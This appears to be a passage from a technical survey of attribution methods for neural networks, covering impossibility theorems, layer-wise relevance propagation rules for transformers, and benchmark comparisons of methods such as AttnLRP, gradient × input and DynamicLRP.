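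In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that some conclusions do not follow from attributions. Their main results concern methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a reference input. It is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

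According to the theorems, if the possible models are varied enough, such scores can be no better than random guessing for answering certain questions about a model, such as whether its output would rise or fall if a feature increased.

An example with one input shows why completeness doesn't help. Compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1). Both are 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so any complete method with a reference of zero gives the input a score of 2 for both. But at x = 2, a small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

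The theorems do not cover SA, because its scores don't add up to a difference in output. The signed gradient gives the correct answer here, with slopes of 1 and −1 for the two models, but SA discards the sign and gives both the same score. For larger changes, even the signed gradient can be misleading.

LRP doesn't fully meet the theorems' conditions either, because the z-plus rule is not linear. In the toy network at input (2, 1, 0), the rule gives (3.33, 1.67, 0) for the class score 2h₁ − h₂ and (1, 0, 0) for h₂ alone. These add up to (4.33, 1.67, 0), but the sum of the two models is 2h₁, for which the rule gives (4, 2, 0).

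LRP can still fail in the same way. If there is only one input and LRP passes the whole class score down to it, that input gets a score of 2 for both f and g. LRP-0 distinguishes f from g, with scores of 2 and −2, but only because it assigns 4 units of g's relevance to a bias.

The theorems rule out a general guarantee based on completeness and linearity, but heatmaps may still be useful for a particular trained network, which may behave much better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model on suitable inputs. The researchers who removed the copyright tag from a horse photograph and pasted it onto a car took this approach.

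## Transformers and the rules for attention

Most of the networks in these tests were convolutional or recurrent. Language models and many image classifiers now use transformers, which contain two operations that the original LRP rules do not cover.

### How a transformer combines tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and in a photograph it is typically a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Each token enters the network as a vector. In an attention layer, every token then collects information from the others. Learned weights turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and the match score of two tokens is the scaled dot product of one token's query and the other's key:

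qⱼᵢ = (queryⱼ · keyᵢ) / √d

Here d is the length of the key vector. For each token j, the softmax function turns the match scores into attention weights pⱼᵢ, which are positive and add up to 1. The output for token j is the weighted sum of the values:

oⱼ = Σᵢ pⱼᵢvᵢ

Each layer has several such attention heads side by side. A feed-forward block of ordinary neurons follows, and skip connections carry each token's vector past both. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a convenient range by subtracting a vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

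yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

### Why the old rules fail

The formula for oⱼ is a weighted sum, like those LRP was designed for, but its weights also depend on the input. Suppose a token has match scores of 1.1 and 0 with two other tokens, whose values are 4 and −2. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If we treat the weights as fixed, the two values get relevances of 3 and −0.5, and the weights get the same relevances if we treat the values as fixed. Doing both distributes 5 units of relevance, twice the output.

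Division causes the opposite problem. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the class score is the first result, 0.6. Gradient × input gives the two inputs 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. Doubling both inputs would leave the score unchanged, so according to the gradient their overall size contributes nothing.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues proved in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) that gradient × input preserves only the fraction ε/(variance + ε) of the total relevance at a layer normalisation, which is about a millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is 0.000001. The individual scores can still be large, as in the example, so they may rank the inputs sensibly even when they are no longer shares of the class score.

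### Relevance combined with attention gradients

Early work avoided part of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads but did not propagate relevance back to the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combined relevance with other quantities to produce a heatmap of the input.

One method for transformers first passes relevance down through positive contributions only. Where two signals meet, at a product or a skip connection, it rescales the relevance of both branches so that the total stays the same. The rescaling matters at skip connections because large opposing signals can nearly cancel, and LRP-0 then gives both branches very large relevances.

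For each block b, they then multiply the relevance R of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, ∇A. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

Āᵇ = I + mean over heads of (∇A × R)⁺

The identity matrix I represents the information each token keeps through the skip connection. Multiplying the matrices from all blocks gives a score for each token's influence on the special token used for classification.

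The relevance pass conserves its total, but the final heatmap does not. It has no negative scores, does not add up to the class score and says nothing about individual neurons. Chefer and colleagues tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with the vision transformer ViT-base, masking 10% to 90% of the pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve:

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
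|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| LRP with positive contributions only | 41.9 | 43.5 |

With ordinary LRP, removing either end of the ranking first had nearly the same effect, so the ranking contained almost no information. LRP also gave nearly the same results for the predicted class as for the true one, which fits the finding by Sixt and colleagues that positive-only rules lose information from the upper layers. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and does not depend on the class, performed almost as well as the new method. The comparison included neither SA nor gradient × input.

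### Attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues stayed closer to LRP. They treat the attention weights as constants, so that attention becomes an ordinary weighted sum:

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ (pⱼᵢvᵢ / Σₘ pⱼₘvₘ) · R(oⱼ)

They also treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean. In the division example, the inputs then get 0.6 and 0. The attention rule follows the same idea as the LSTM rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. To apply these rules, a programmer marks the quantities as constants and computes gradient × input. This took 0.012 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient × input and 0.024 for the prediction itself.

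The method conserves relevance except for what biases absorb, but it does not account for why a token received attention. If a question leads a model to attend to a name in a passage, the method assigns the question's words no relevance for directing attention there.

In the small example, removing a token changes the output by more than the token's relevance suggests. Removing the second token shifts all the attention to the first and raises the output by 1.5, although the second token's relevance was only −0.5. Removing the first token lowers the output by 4.5, although its relevance was 3. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about such disagreements.

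Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting with a blank text and restoring the most relevant tokens first. The table gives the average probability of the correct class, so higher is better:

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
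| Constant normalisation only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule, and the attention rule alone lowered the result on IMDB. In another experiment, on handwritten digits represented as graphs, the sum of an image's gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the class score. The scores still ranked the parts of the digit nearly as well as LRP (0.942 against 0.948), so a method can rank parts well even when it violates conservation.

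### Rules for softmax and products

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance flow through the attention weights as well. At each product of a weight and a value, they split the relevance equally:

R(pⱼᵢ) from this product = R(vᵢ) from this product = ½ · (pⱼᵢvᵢ / oⱼ) · R(oⱼ)

The equal split of relevance between the two factors of a product can be derived from a Taylor expansion or from Shapley values with a reference of zero. In the Shapley derivation, the factors get equal shares because the product is zero if either one is missing.

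For the softmax, they use a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₘ R(pₘ))

This rule does not pass on all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a softmax over N match scores outputs 1/N for each even when all the scores are zero, which they treat as a hidden bias that can absorb relevance. For layer normalisation, they use essentially the same rule as Ali and colleagues.

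In the small example, the three approaches give:

| Method | First value | Second value | Match scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −0.5 | 1.24 | 3.74 |
| Constant attention weights | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.62 | 1.87 |

Under AttnLRP, the missing 0.63 stays in the softmax. Rules that force the softmax to pass on all the relevance can fail badly, because a match score of zero may then receive relevance, and the next step divides by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on LLaMA 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the relevance scores reached about 10¹⁵, compared with at most 4 under AttnLRP.

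The equal split's success is surprising, since a similar rule did no better than chance on LSTMs. One likely reason for the difference is that skip connections in a transformer carry relevance past the attention layers. In an LSTM, if every gate along the memory takes half the relevance, only about a thousandth remains after ten steps.

For the perturbation tests, Achtibat and colleagues used a measure from Blücher and colleagues, the area between the curve for removing the least relevant inputs first and the curve for removing the most relevant first. They calculated it from class scores on 3,200 photographs and 4,000 texts per data set. For Mixtral 8x7b, which sends each token to a few of several subnetworks, they counted how often the highest-scoring token was in the part of a passage that answers a question.

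| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| Constant attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
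| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

The new attention rules made little difference on photographs. Almost all the improvement came from using the gamma rule in the ordinary layers, where it suppresses gradient noise as it does in convolutional networks. Achtibat and colleagues chose the rules and γ values with the same kind of perturbation test used to compare the methods, which favours their method somewhat, although they also tuned several of its competitors.

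The rules for products matter more on text. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral also multiply signals in their feed-forward blocks, and Mixtral multiplies each subnetwork's output by a softmax weight. Replacing the constant-weight rules with AttnLRP's in attention alone raised Mixtral's result from 50% to 70%. Doing so in the feed-forward blocks brought it to 78%, and doing so in the routing between subnetworks brought it to 96%.

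These results do not settle how SA compares with LRP on transformers, because the paper's version of SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, whereas SA ignores the sign. Hooker and colleagues had found that this difference can change the outcome completely.

AttnLRP is fast but needs a lot of memory. It takes about one backward pass, or two forward passes and one backward pass when activations are recomputed to save memory. Perturbation methods, which suppress one token at a time, need a forward pass for each token but hardly any extra memory. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with 4,096 tokens, LRP exceeded the memory of four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, while the perturbation methods could still run.

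### Positional information

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods assigned no relevance to this information.

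For position vectors, the remedy is to use the epsilon rule to divide each token's relevance between the word and its position. For rotations, each layer's rotation receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. The positive scores are then added up over all layers.

When the most relevant tokens were restored first, Bakish and colleagues' method had an average score of 0.377 on multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3 8B, compared with 0.365 for AttnLRP. The difference was smaller for next-word prediction, 0.562 against 0.559. Positional relevance alone scored 0.374 and 0.557 on the two tasks. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that position carries much of the evidence. However, the relevance of a rotated query or key also depends on the token's content, so these scores don't isolate the effect of position.

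Part of the improvement may also come from how the method adds up scores. On film reviews with LLaMA 2 7B, it scored 0.796 and AttnLRP scored 0.779, but without the separate positive sums for each layer, the method's score fell to 0.759. These sums also discard negative evidence, so the final heatmap's values no longer add up to the class score, even though the rules conserve relevance. For the vision transformer DeiT, the method identified irrelevant patches better than AttnLRP but did worse in half the tests that removed the most relevant pixels first.

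### Comparing and automating the methods

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a benchmark that does not delete words. Like Poerner and colleagues, they use subject-verb agreement, in real sentences and with BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA 3. They explain the difference between the scores of the singular and plural verb forms, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. They then measure, for instance, how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject.

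The benchmark includes SA, gradient × input, LRP with constant attention weights, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit also treats attention weights as constants, but it does not trace contributions back through the feed-forward blocks. Its token scores therefore leave out each block's contribution, which must be added separately for the total to equal the output.

Arras and colleagues also show that AttnLRP is equivalent to gradient × input with modified derivatives, which makes it simpler and faster to run. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses LRP in this form to estimate sensitivity in forecasting models, substituting an input's average absolute relevance for its average squared derivative. Averaging over many examples may bring the relevance and sensitivity rankings closer together, but for a single prediction they can be opposite, as they were in the toy network with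 three inputs.

All these methods need new code whenever a model contains a new kind of layer. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that deep learning software keeps for backpropagation.

This record often lacks numbers that LRP needs. For example, the derivative of a sum a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software does not need to store a and b, but LRP uses them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, continues down the network until it can reconstruct the missing numbers, and then completes the postponed calculations.

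The rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. The program can therefore process these models, but this figure doesn't measure whether its explanations are right. For addition, the paper describes a rule that divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute values. Bach and colleagues had used the same formula as a counterexample in 2015 because it assigns positive relevance to a term that lowered the score. In a transformer, this problem would affect every skip connection where the two signals have opposite signs.

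Lee and Millan Arias measured faithfulness on four models. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on the area between the perturbation curves, while gradient × input scored −0.003, about the same as a random order. A group outside Berlin has thus confirmed LRP's lead over gradient × input. But DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in this test, so the result is only weak evidence about AttnLRP's softmax rule. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second and used 1.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6.0 images per second and 0.96 gigabytes for AttnLRP. On the convolutional network VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and sensitivity analysis scored 0.73.

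In question answering, the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer 94% of the time for RoBERTa-large (335 million parameters) and 95% of the time for Flan-T5-large (780 million). This test is easy for RoBERTa because it answers by marking the first and last token of a phrase in the passage, and skip connections link those outputs directly to the same tokens.

### Tracing internal components

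LRP calculates a score for every neuron as it works back to the input, so it can also show which parts of a model contributed to a prediction. The documentation for LXT, the AttnLRP software library, suggests using these scores to label neurons and steer a model.

Achtibat and colleagues changed a prediction of the language model Phi-1.5 by manipulating two of its neurons. The model originally completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the neurons most relevant to this prediction was in layer 17 and responded to texts about cold. They switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, which they had found by explaining a sentence about sweets. The model's completion then placed ice bears in a candy store.

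The intervention confirms that these neurons can affect the output, which a heatmap could not show. But amplifying a neuron for sweets would probably have changed the answer even if LRP's relevance score for the cold neuron had been wrong. Switching off equally active neurons with low relevance would be a better control.

More recent work applies the idea on a larger scale. *CRANE* (2026) sums each neuron's relevance over all tokens of a text to find neurons that matter for a particular language. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also attributes outputs to components, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attributes them to internal representations and weights.

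### Explaining long answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token's score needs its own explanation. Achtibat and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 a passage and asked how high an Everest expedition had climbed in 1922. After writing that the expedition "reached 8," the model produced the token 3. AttnLRP correctly gave the highest relevance to the matching digit in the passage. This explains why a 3 followed the 8, but not why the model began with an 8 or answered in a full sentence.

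LRP can explain a whole answer by adding up the heatmaps of its tokens in a single backward pass. For Mixtral, Achtibat and colleagues included only the tokens that contained the answer itself. An essay of several hundred tokens often has no such short passage. A sum over all tokens would mix the evidence for important claims with the evidence for commas and articles, and a word that supported one sentence and opposed another could end up with a score near zero.

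Much of the relevance may also fall on text that the model generated earlier. Tracing this relevance back to the prompt requires explaining those earlier tokens in turn. LRP can explain each token's score, but not the random draw that many systems use to choose among likely tokens.

A heatmap for a single token can help check whether a model drew on the supplied document or on an irrelevant part of the prompt. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP scores to reduce invented content while a model is answering. But a heatmap doesn't show whether the answer is true, since a model can copy an error from a document. It also doesn't show knowledge stored in the weights. In the ice bear example, it can highlight "ice" and "bear", but the fact that connects them to the Arctic isn't in the prompt.

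All these methods also require access to a model's weights and activations. Outsiders can therefore apply them to open models such as LLaMA and Mixtral, but not to the strongest commercial models, which they can use only through an interface.
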